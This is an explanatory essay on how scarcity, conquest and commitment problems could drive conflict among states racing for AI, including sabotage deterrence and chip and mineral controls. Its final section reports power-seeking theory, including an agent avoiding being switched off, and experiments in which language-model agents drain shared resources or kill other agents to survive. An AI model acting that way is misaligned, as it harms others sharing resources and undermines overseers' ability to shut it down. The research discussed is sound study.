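The value of a deposit changes as it runs down. In *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012), how this affects the incentive to fight depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut their use when the price rises by 1 percent. Demand is inelastic when the elasticity is below 1. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the supply halves, the price has to quadruple before buyers halve their use, so their total bill doubles. If the elasticity is 2, the price rises by only 41 percent and the bill falls by 29 percent.

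In the model, one country owns an exhaustible resource, and another needs it and can either buy it or invade. In the simplest case, an invader captures everything that is left for a fixed military cost. Its gain from war is then all the money it would otherwise have paid the owner, minus that cost. If the future bill is 100 and a war would cost 150, invading doesn't pay. But if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, the bill reaches 200 by the time half of the resource is gone, and invading would then save the country 50.

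War usually destroys part of the prize, so the invader also has to be able to capture a large enough share. In the model, that share is 50 percent when the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and about 77 percent when it is 0.1. The threshold is higher at 0.1 because an invader that can't easily cut its use suffers more from what the fighting destroys. Acemoglu and colleagues cite estimates of between 0.01 and 0.1 for oil in the short run. At an elasticity of 0.1, a country would eventually invade if it could capture 90 percent of the oil, but not if invading would destroy half of it.

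Competition among the owner's companies can make the war start sooner. Companies that expect an invasion sell what they can before they lose it. This makes the resource scarcer, which makes an invasion more attractive. If they can extract as fast as they like, the war starts immediately, however much it harms their country, because no single company can prevent it by extracting less.

The owner's government can sometimes keep the peace by slowing extraction. But the buyer then has to stay armed to get good terms, and the owner in effect pays for those arms through the terms it offers. If the arms are expensive enough, this control of the trade can cause a war that an open market would have avoided.

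The theory applies best to fuels and minerals, because nobody uses up land or sunlight, and factories make new chips every year. For minerals, the effect of AI depends on how quickly it finds substitutes. If AI gives buyers alternatives and pushes the elasticity of demand above 1, the incentive to fight falls as the resource runs down. If AI raises demand for a metal years before anyone finds a replacement, the danger of conflict is greatest in those years. Acemoglu and colleagues note that demand for oil is more elastic in the long run than in the short run, but its elasticity is still below 1, so decades of looking for alternatives have not raised it enough.

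### What the record of resource wars shows

Countries have often fought over resources. Chile fought Bolivia and Peru over guano deposits in the War of the Pacific (1879–1884), and Acemoglu and colleagues report that victory increased Chile's treasury by 900 percent. In the Chaco War (1932–1935), Paraguay took land from Bolivia that people wrongly thought held a lot of oil. But a list of such wars leaves out the countries that never attacked their oil-rich neighbours.

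Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2013), in *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars*, avoided this problem by studying 606 pairs of neighbouring countries after the Second World War, including pairs that stayed at peace. They measured how far each country's nearest oil field was from the other country. If countries fight to capture oil, they should fight more often when the oil is close to the border, where it is easier to reach and hold. Oil money can also pay for weapons wherever the oil is, so the effect of distance helps separate the two explanations.

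The table gives the estimated chance that a pair of countries will use force against each other in a given year. Force here includes blockades and border clashes as well as wars.

| Position of the oil | Yearly chance (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither country has oil | 3.1 |
| One country has oil, right at the border | 11.6 |
| Both have oil, one at the border and the other very far away | 8.6 |
| Both have oil, at the same middling distance | 4.1 |

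When only one country has oil and it is very far from the border, the chance of conflict is about the same as for a pair without oil. Full wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, are much rarer. An average pair of countries has a 0.4 percent chance of war in a given year. Even in the most dangerous position, with one country's oil at the border, the chance is only 2.6 percent.

The results also hold for oil discovered after the border was settled, so they don't just reflect armies drawing borders around oil fields. Caselli and colleagues found that oil-rich countries were less likely to be the attacker, especially if their oil was close to the border, which fits the idea that they have something to lose.

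The main weakness is that the evidence comes mostly from comparing a country's relations with different neighbours. Some other difference between those neighbours could therefore explain part of the pattern. A stricter test would compare the same pair of countries before and after an oil discovery. Caselli and colleagues tried this, but there were too few discoveries and border changes, and most of their results lost statistical significance. The data also cover how often countries fight, but not whether the winner made a profit.

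### Whether conquest pays

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman examined five cases in which one state controlled another industrial society: Germany in Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, France and Belgium in the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire in East Asia, Germany in Western Europe in the Second World War, and the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe. He concluded that a sufficiently ruthless conqueror can extract a great deal from a modern economy. Rich societies produce more than their people need to survive, and most people keep working when resistance is dangerous. These societies' railways, telephones and police also help the occupier keep control.

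Stephen Brooks replied in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) that advanced economies had since become harder to exploit. Companies now spread production across many countries, so an invader captures only part of a supply chain. More of an economy's value also depends on skilled people, who can leave or do poor work, and on foreign investors, who can stay away.

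Brooks's argument fits a chip factory, which needs its engineers and a steady supply of parts from abroad, including from ASML. Liberman's fits a copper mine or a hydroelectric dam better, because most of the value stays in place and a fairly small crew can run it. But five cases, all from before 1990, can't show how often conquest pays. An occupation can also cover its own running costs without ever repaying the cost of the war.

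### Which terms AI would change

AI could affect every term in the calculation, and some of the effects would help the defender. The table uses invented numbers for the same deposit worth 100, and assumes that holding it accounts for 20 of the original cost of 45. Each of the first four rows adds one change to the row above, and the last row changes the chance of success in the other direction.

| Situation | Chance of success (%) | Share that survives (%) | Cost | Gain from seizing |
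|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| Machines replace local workers | 80 | 90 | 45 | 27 |
| Holding the site costs half as much | 80 | 90 | 35 | 37 |
| Attack becomes easier | 90 | 90 | 35 | 46 |
| Defence becomes easier instead | 50 | 90 | 35 | 10 |

Buying at 60 still yields 40, so in this example seizing beats buying only after all three changes in the attacker's favor. Anyone who argues that AI will make conquest profitable should therefore say which terms will change and by how much.

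AI would most clearly reduce the need for local labour. Mining companies already run driverless trucks in Western Australia from a control centre in Perth, more than a thousand kilometres away. But these mines still need repair crews, and they operate in peacetime, when nobody is cutting their communications. Remote control can also help the owner, who could build in a way to disable the mine from far away so that less of its value would survive a seizure.

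Holding territory might become cheaper if drones and cameras replaced soldiers and AI read the messages that human censors have no time for. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a dictator with a loyal automated army, and such an army could be used abroad as well as at home. Oil fields far from a border could also lose some of their protection if supply lines became cheaper. But people who resist an occupation can buy cheap drones too. No country has yet held a large territory mainly with machines, so we can only guess how large these effects would be.

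It is hardest to predict whether AI will favour attack or defence. The war in Ukraine is the best recent evidence on drones, which both sides have used in enormous numbers. Between 2023 and 2025 the front line moved slowly, because drones made it dangerous for either side to gather troops to attack. This suggests that drones helped the defence there, but most of them had human pilots, and both sides had similar technology. A country with much better AI than its opponent might attack far more successfully.

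Many attractive targets also have protection that doesn't depend on this balance. A country with nuclear weapons can threaten an attacker with losses far greater than the value of any mine, unless AI undermines that threat. Caselli and colleagues cite research suggesting that superpowers that import oil often protect the countries that supply it. The most exposed owners would therefore be weak countries without nuclear weapons or a strong ally.

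A leading AI country might not need to invade weak countries to take their resources. If a weak country's companies and public services depended on foreign AI, the supplier's government could threaten to cut off access unless it received mining rights or land. This would leave the site undamaged and require no occupying army. In the example, a threat that costs 5 and has only a 50 percent chance of working would yield 45 on average, which is more than buying and almost as much as the most favourable invasion. Repeated threats would cost more, however, because other customers would start looking for suppliers that don't make such demands.

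## Judging when rivals hoard, race or strike first

War destroys things, so some division of the prize would nearly always leave both sides better off than fighting over it would. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why governments that understand this sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it.

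### A promise that won't hold

Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods (all the numbers are invented). A war would decide who gets the prize in both periods and would cost each side 0.1. One country is in decline, with a 0.7 chance of winning if it fights now but only 0.2 if it waits until the second period.

Fighting now gives the declining country 0.7 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.3, and the rising country 0.3 × 2 − 0.1, or 0.5. Together that is 1.8, but the prize is worth 2, so a deal could leave both better off. For example, splitting the prize 70–30 in both periods would give them 1.4 and 0.6.

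By the second period, a war would give the declining country only 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.1, so the rising country can demand 0.9 and get it. Both countries can see this in advance. The most the rising country can credibly offer is the whole prize in the first period and 0.1 in the second, a total of 1.1. That is less than 1.3, so the declining country attacks, although both would have preferred the 70–30 split.

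If the declining country's chance of winning later is 0.5 instead of 0.2, it can expect 0.4 in the second period. It can then get up to 1.4 from peace, so it has no reason to attack.

The figure of 1.1 assumes that the rising country makes the final demand. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes only that the rising country won't accept less than it could get by fighting. In the second period it could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, leaving up to 0.3 for the declining country. Peace could then be worth 1.3 to the declining country, the same as war. If the declining country's later chance of winning were 0.1, it would attack under either assumption.

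As Fearon stresses, the declining country fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. It can do so even if it doesn't fear an attack and neither side is greedy or wrong about the other. With AI, the declining country would be one that is strong today, perhaps because it has a large army, but expects a rival's AI to make this strength worth less. A country already too weak to win gains nothing by attacking early.

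### How large the shift has to be

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) shows that, with two periods of equal length and countries that care as much about the future as about the present, peace fails when the rising country's chance of winning more than doubles, as in the example, where it goes from 0.3 to 0.8. The declining country's cost of war doesn't affect this condition, because it makes fighting less attractive now and weakens the country's bargaining position later by the same amount.

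A rapid advance in AI might leave only a short time in which the leader could compensate its rival, followed by a long future in which it had the upper hand. Powell's main case fits this better. It has no final period, both countries are patient, and war destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute. War then breaks out if the shift in the chance of winning, Δ, is large enough that

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

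If war destroys 10 percent, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 30 percent, the shift has to exceed 43 points, and if it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. Nuclear powers should therefore be much less willing to fight a preventive war than countries that can fight without much destruction.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon's reading of 1914 is more cautious. German leaders feared Russia's growing army and accepted a serious risk of war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fear of decline made them more willing to take that risk, but it probably wouldn't have caused a war by itself.

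Powell adds that the cost of staying armed can be a separate reason to fight. If keeping up with a rival costs 3 units a year and a war that removed the threat would cost 20, the war looks cheaper after seven years, provided the country wins. The AI race is already expensive. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the largest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion, or 2 percent of American GDP. But the companies expect to earn that money back from customers, so not all of it is a cost of deterrence.

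### Surprise and secrecy

An advantage to attacking first can also make peace hard to keep. Suppose two equally strong countries dispute a prize, and each would lose the equivalent of 15 percent of the prize by fighting, whoever won. If attacking first gives no advantage, both prefer peace under any split that gives each more than 35 percent. If the attacker has a 60 percent chance of winning, each needs more than 45 percent. If that chance is 70 percent, each needs more than 55 percent, which no split can provide, so at least one side always expects to gain by attacking.

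Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself. European governments had lived in peace with the same weapons for years before 1914. He thinks it is more plausible that it leaves less room for a deal and so makes other disputes more dangerous. Cyberattacks might have this effect, since a government that has found a weakness in a rival's data centres may lose the chance to use it when the rival installs an update.

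His other main explanation for war is private information. In 1904 Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance against Russia if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders felt almost certain they would win. Japan couldn't correct them without exposing its plans. An AI company or government faces a similar difficulty if it wants to prove how good its unreleased model is, because the proof may help others build one. But more information doesn't always bring peace. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight as it learned what Hitler wanted.

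### When the prize also brings power

Some concessions make the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it couldn't trust Stalin not to use them to press for more. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that two countries can avoid war over such a prize if each small transfer changes the chance of winning only slightly. One country takes a slice at a time, each small enough that the other would rather give it up than fight.

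Where this ends depends on how much each slice adds to the chance of winning. In Hirshleifer's ratio formula, for example, a country that holds 60 percent of a resource has a 69 percent chance of winning a war if the decisiveness m is 2. It can demand more than it has, and each gain strengthens its next demand, until the other country has little or nothing left. If m is 0.5, its chance is only 55 percent, so the country with less can demand some of the resource back, and the two end up roughly equal.

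Power can therefore concentrate without a war, and a long peace between the leading AI countries would not refute the claim that power will concentrate. To test that claim, observers would have to look at what the weaker side keeps giving up.

War becomes possible again when a single transfer makes the chance of winning jump, as handing over a mountain pass might. Powell shows that the jump has to reach a minimum size if war destroys part of the prize. If war destroys 10 percent, that minimum is about 11 percentage points.

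Compute may be a prize of this kind because the chips a country buys this year can help it design next year's weapons and chips. Refined minerals may be another because they go into missiles and motors, and because a country that refines most of the supply can threaten to cut others off. Chips are easy to sell in small lots, so Fearon's peaceful result could apply to them, but the ability to manufacture them is harder to divide. Nobody knows whether there is a threshold amount of compute that is just enough to automate AI research. If there is, the shipment that brings a country to it would shift power far more than earlier ones.

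Chadefaux extends the idea by letting countries bargain directly over what makes them strong. The rising side can then give up enough of its future strength to make its promises credible, and in his basic model war never happens. He points to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. The result can fail when one side cares more about the future than the other, more than two countries are involved, or domestic politics interferes. France ordered its troops to withdraw 10 kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, but this did not prevent the war.

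This gives an awkward argument for selling chips to a rival. If China fears being left behind, American chip sales reduce the shift in power it expects, and chip controls increase it. The sales would also make China stronger, which the American government fears. The theory doesn't show which danger is greater, but people who defend the controls should also count the danger of adding to China's fear.

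### Cutting corners to finish first

Rivals can also do damage by hurrying. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race to build the first powerful AI, in which a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

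A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that n teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The price is a higher risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it wins. The two effects balance when

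s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, and with μ and e both equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Their formulas give these percentages for other cases:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
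| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when μ is larger, meaning that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. Surprisingly, it is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that learns its rival is close behind takes more risks to stay ahead.

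The model has one race, one winner and no way for the teams to make an agreement. In a market where several companies can succeed, a company loses less by coming second, so the pressure is weaker. Precautions may also help a team win if customers or regulators reject dangerous products. I would be especially wary of the zeros, since they require teams to have no idea how good they are.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

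In that model nobody can stop the leader, but Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that governments would try. They expect a government to threaten sabotage if a rival came close to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The sabotage could range from secret interference with training to a physical attack on a data centre. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM as a way to turn an impulse that states would have anyway into stable deterrence.

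The two-period example shows how this could prevent a war. Suppose the declining country can sabotage its rival's AI project at a cost of 0.1, and that success would keep the declining country's later chance of winning at 0.7. The second period is then worth 0.6 to it if the sabotage works and 0.1 if it fails. With an 80 percent chance of success and no retaliation, sabotage can give it up to 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.4, which is more than the 1.3 it gets from war.

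If the rival protects its project so well that sabotage has only a 20 percent chance of working, the total falls to 1.1 and war is the better choice again. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises this objection to MAIM, arguing that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

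A second problem is knowing when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM assumes. Suppose that 10 out of 100 large projects are close to superintelligence, and that a spy agency flags 80 percent of those but also 20 percent of the others. It would raise 26 alarms, 18 of them false, so a state that acted on every alarm would mostly sabotage projects that posed no such threat.

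MIRI's *Refining MAIM* discusses an older proposal for an international agreement whose members would be willing to bomb an illegal data centre. The proposal assumes that outsiders can detect when a project reaches a certain level of progress, and that stopping it at that point would prevent smarter-than-human AI. MAIM relies on similar assumptions. But if the important knowledge is in researchers' heads or in copied files, destroying a building may only delay the project.

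Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, says that MAIM starts from the belief that superintelligence leads to world domination. A government that doubts this has less reason to risk a war over a data centre. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Resilience would directly ease the commitment problem, because a country whose defences can survive a rival's AI expects a smaller shift in power.

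Attacks on data centres have already happened, though for other reasons. *AI Sovereignty* reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a drone damaged another in Bahrain. Services failed across the region. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre project in the Emirates but did not attack it. Cheap drones can evidently damage such sites, which is part of what MAIM requires, but these attacks provide no evidence about whether the threat of one would make a great power stop an AI project.

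### Chip controls and mineral controls

The United States and China have fought over AI's inputs mostly with export controls, which cost far less than war and which a government can reverse. It helps to separate a government's stated reason for a control from the control's effect on the rival's access to those inputs.

| Move | Stated reason | Effect on access | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: the US restricts sales of the best AI chips and chipmaking tools to China | Possible military use | China loses the best chips, but Nvidia designs slower ones that the rules allow | Chinese companies stock up, and China puts more money into its own chips |
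| July 2023: China announces export licences for gallium and germanium | National security | Exports nearly stop in August, then partly recover | Foreign buyers look for other suppliers |
| October 2023: the US restricts the slower chips too | Gaps in the earlier rules | Nvidia designs a weaker chip, the H20 | Within days, China announces licences for graphite |
| December 2024: the US restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Possible military use | Chinese companies find it harder to make AI chips | The next day, China bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
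| April 2025: China requires licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | National security and non-proliferation | Some foreign carmakers halt production | The two governments negotiate, and the US invests in its own suppliers |
| October 2025: China extends its controls to more rare earths and to some goods made abroad | National security | Limited, because China soon suspends the new rules | The US threatens a further 100 percent tariff, then agrees to a one-year truce |
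| December 2025: the US offers to allow sales of the H200, a much better chip than the H20, for a quarter of the revenue | American jobs and leadership | China could regain access to a strong chip | Chinese officials at first hold back purchases |

The stated reasons for the controls are incomplete. Three weeks before the 2022 controls, the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in the most important technologies. China cited national security for its mineral controls, but several of them followed American measures so closely that retaliation was probably also a motive.

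The American government has both tightened and loosened its limits on chip exports. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 chip to China, and that summer it agreed to allow them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. It also withdrew a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. It evidently weighed commercial interests and the damage from Chinese retaliation against widening its lead.

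A buyer who doesn't trust a foreign government to keep allowing exports will hoard by buying early. If buyers use 100 tonnes of a metal a year and each wants an extra six months' supply, demand that year rises to 150 tonnes, even though nobody is using more of the metal. The price then rises, which leads others to stock up too.

Governments are also trying to secure supplies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to take a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. In February 2026 the American government announced Project Vault, a mineral reserve worth about $12 billion. In December 2025 it had launched Pax Silica, a coalition with partners such as Japan and South Korea to secure the supply chain for AI. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want democracies to cooperate on data centres as well, because they think not even the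 United States can build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

Stockpiles and new suppliers weaken a rival's control over time, which creates a smaller commitment problem. If China expects other countries to refine their own rare earths in ten years, its threat to cut them off is most valuable now. The same is true of American chip controls if Chinese factories are catching up. But using the threat speeds up the search for substitutes.

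### Which input to build up or attack

*AI Sovereignty*, by Clancy and Naugle, presents a causal-loop diagram, a map of which quantities raise or lower which others. It can help readers think about where two rival countries might act next. The diagram covers accelerators (AI chips), electricity, water, data and skilled workers, each of which takes a different time to expand. A shortage prompts a country to invest in more capacity, which may arrive too late. The diagram treats both countries alike, so each can either remove its own shortages or make its rival's worse.

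A rival can do the most harm by attacking whichever input is scarcest and slowest to replace, which adds a choice of target to a simple model of an arms race. The rival could use missiles or cyberattacks, or stir up local opposition to a power line.

Clancy and Naugle call the model preliminary and qualitative. It has no estimates of how strong each loop is, so it can show that an arms race could develop but not how likely one is. Their proposed measure of sovereignty can also mislead. It divides the computing capacity a country controls by all the capacity it can use, so a country with 6 units of its own and 4 rented from abroad scores 60 percent. If the foreign supplier cuts it off, its score rises to 100 percent even though it has lost 40 percent of its capacity.

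### What restrains the rivals

Mutual dependence has been the strongest restraint so far. The October 2025 truce came after each government had shown that it could hurt the other's industries. It required little trust, because both sides suspended controls for a year and could bring them back. A deal to permanently close factories or destroy chips would have been much harder to reach, since the side that went first would have lost its leverage.

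Some AI companies have called for restraint too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating on the pace of progress, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because a company can let evaluators in without falling behind. A company that slows down alone may lose its position, so it has to wait for others before making promises about pace.

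Later that month the United States announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with another exchange planned by November. Such a channel can keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, so it helps with the problem of private information. It helps much less with the commitment problem, in which both sides understand each other but still can't rely on each other's promises.

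### What would make a commitment verifiable

A promise to limit AI is easiest to check when it covers things that are large or that few companies can make. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, and a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power is hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the electricity. They would learn much less about software, and a country could keep to its chip limit and still pull ahead by using a better training method.

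Inspectors also have to find a violation before it changes the balance of power too much. Powell's condition gives a rough idea of how often they would need to inspect. Suppose that secret work on AI would raise a country's chance of winning a war by 3 percentage points a month, and that a war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake. A shift of 25 points would then be enough to cause a war, so inspections every eight months would barely be in time. If war would destroy only 10 percent, inspections would have to take place at least every three months. They would need to be more frequent still if the other side took several months to respond.

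Inspections can give away secrets, such as how good a rival's AI models are, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams are usually less careful when they know this. An inspector would reveal less by reporting only whether a site is within the agreed limit.

Some agreements depend less on detecting cheating. If two governments kept part of their compute in a shared data centre that either could switch off, each would give up some of the power it might later use to break the deal. This would work only if neither had enough chips elsewhere to carry on without the shared centre.

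## Checking what AI agents do when resources run short

Governments and companies may increasingly leave buying, bidding and scheduling to AI agents, which are systems that take many steps on their own towards a goal. Such agents could make a shortage worse in two ways. Suppose a company tells an agent to rent chips for a project. If the agent outbids a university for the last chips, it is doing what its owner wants, and the problem is competition between owners. If it finishes the project and keeps renting chips that nobody asked for, it is pursuing something other than what its owner wants. More obedient agents would stop the unrequested renting but not the competition between owners, so we can learn little about one problem from evidence about the other.

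### Why most goals favour acquiring resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. This is the usual reason to expect AI agents to rent resources without being asked. A system that plays chess could use more computing power to look further ahead, and one that designs drugs could use it to test more molecules. Neither has to value power for its own sake. Omohundro called these tendencies drives because he expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted", so he did not think they were inevitable.

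The argument is weaker for modest goals. An agent that has to book one flight gains almost nothing from a second data centre, and the effort of getting one may outweigh that gain.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the argument into a simple model that divides the world into regions. An agent's actions in each region use up some resources and may release others, and the agent adds up how much it values what happens in every region. Suppose it places no value on what happens in a region where people live. If it can take more resources from that region than it uses there, and can use the surplus somewhere it does care about, its best plan includes taking them.

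In this model, the agent trades or cooperates only as long as that gains it more than taking the resources would. A government makes the same comparison when it decides whether to buy a mine or seize it. An agent that gets better robots may therefore stop trading and start taking. The agent leaves people alone for their own sake only if its goals give the region where they live more value than their resources would have elsewhere.

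*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and his co-authors, examines how many possible goals would favour keeping options open. Its main theorem concerns an agent that always acts in the best way for its goal. Suppose one action leads to a set of outcomes, and another leads to a larger set that contains a copy of the first. For any way of assigning rewards to outcomes, the action with more outcomes is at least as likely to be the best choice in at least half of the possible ways of shuffling those rewards.

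For example, suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If the rewards are random and only the final outcome counts, staying on is best nine-tenths of the time.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and his co-authors measure power as the average reward an agent could get from a given position, across possible goals, if it acted in the best way for each one. With random rewards between 0 and 1, this is 1/2 for a position with one possible final outcome, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. But gaining more power is not always the best way to reach a goal. In an example from the paper's appendix, one action gives the agent a power of 3/4 and another gives it 2/3, yet the second action is more often the best one.

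In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions how far such results support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. One gap is that developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. If they train an agent to switch off when told, the nine-tenths figure in the example doesn't apply to that agent. Another is that an agent can keep its options open without taking anything from anyone else. Avoiding being switched off, for example, doesn't give it any land or chips.

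In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that AI agents will seek power by default, but concludes that it may not predict much. Often we can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. For example, a mine may be worth more than a laboratory to one agent and less to another. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal. It therefore predicts least about agents with limited means, the only ones researchers can test today.

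### The 2024 fishery

Experiments with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, mostly test how they share resources. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see what the others took and can discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake never recovers. Two other versions use a pasture and a river. A run succeeds if the resource lasts 12 months.

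The agents can take 50 tons a month forever, or 10 each. If each takes 12, the lake is empty in the third month.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs of each version. GPT-4o succeeded most often, in 53 percent of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 percent. Most models never succeeded, and several used up the resource in the first month. When they stopped four of the better models from communicating, overuse rose by 22 percent. When they added one agent that pursued only its own profit to a group of GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell from 53 to 33 percent.

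Piatti and colleagues also told each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This made the resource last four months longer on average. They attribute the improvement to universalization, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. But the instruction also included the sustainable limit, which many of these models couldn't work out. A fairer test would give some agents only the limit and others only the moral question. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the same instruction, including the limit.

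### Agents with no stated goal

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) came closer to testing whether agents seek resources for themselves, because its agents had no assigned goal. The agents move around a grid, use energy at every step and die when it runs out. They can share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid.

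GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of these trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

When the prompt also told GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell to 17 percent. The study doesn't report the number of trials, but its averages and standard deviations are consistent with six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the extra sentence and in one with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance about 8 percent of the time.

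In another test, agents were told to collect treasure, and in some trials the path crossed a deadly poison zone. GPT-4o obeyed in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was not. It may have turned back to preserve itself, or because it couldn't collect the treasure if it died.

### Scarcity and competing owners

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests how the degree of scarcity affects restraint. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) share an energy reserve, which refills fastest when it is half full. Each has to keep its own electricity supply going as long as possible, and the prompt warns that heavy use can reduce what is available later. The agents can't communicate, but they can protect the reserve by cutting some of their demand or contributing their own surplus.

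Together the agents need 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. When the reserve could refill by at least that much each round, all three models kept it at or very near a healthy level. When it could refill by no more than 10 kilowatt-hours in one condition and 9.2 in another, they ran it down. At the slower rate, it became effectively empty in 29 of 30 runs. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the full experiment had 180 runs of 24 rounds, with ten runs for each model in each condition.

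Self-interest alone doesn't explain the result either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round 95 percent as much as the one before. At 90 percent they would drain it, much as the models did. A power cut 24 rounds away counts for 29 percent as much as one now at the 95 percent rate, but only 8 percent as much at the 90 percent rate. The models may have been short-sighted, or they may not have understood how the reserve refills. More reasoning greatly reduced the problem for Gemini but not for the other two.

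*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to simulating a world of competing owners. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote hundreds of strategies for sharing a resource, some after being told to be selfish and some after being told to help the group. In one game, the agents can't communicate, and each can take a restrained amount or twice as much. The resource lasts if every agent is restrained, but a full stock is gone after one round if they all take double.

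The study then simulates 512 users who tend to copy the model and instruction of users who earn more. Across 100 simulations, groups of 4 ended up with 91 percent of the best possible welfare on the study's scale, while groups of 64 ended up with 15 percent. In the small groups, 44 percent of users told their agents to be selfish, compared with 81 percent in the large ones.

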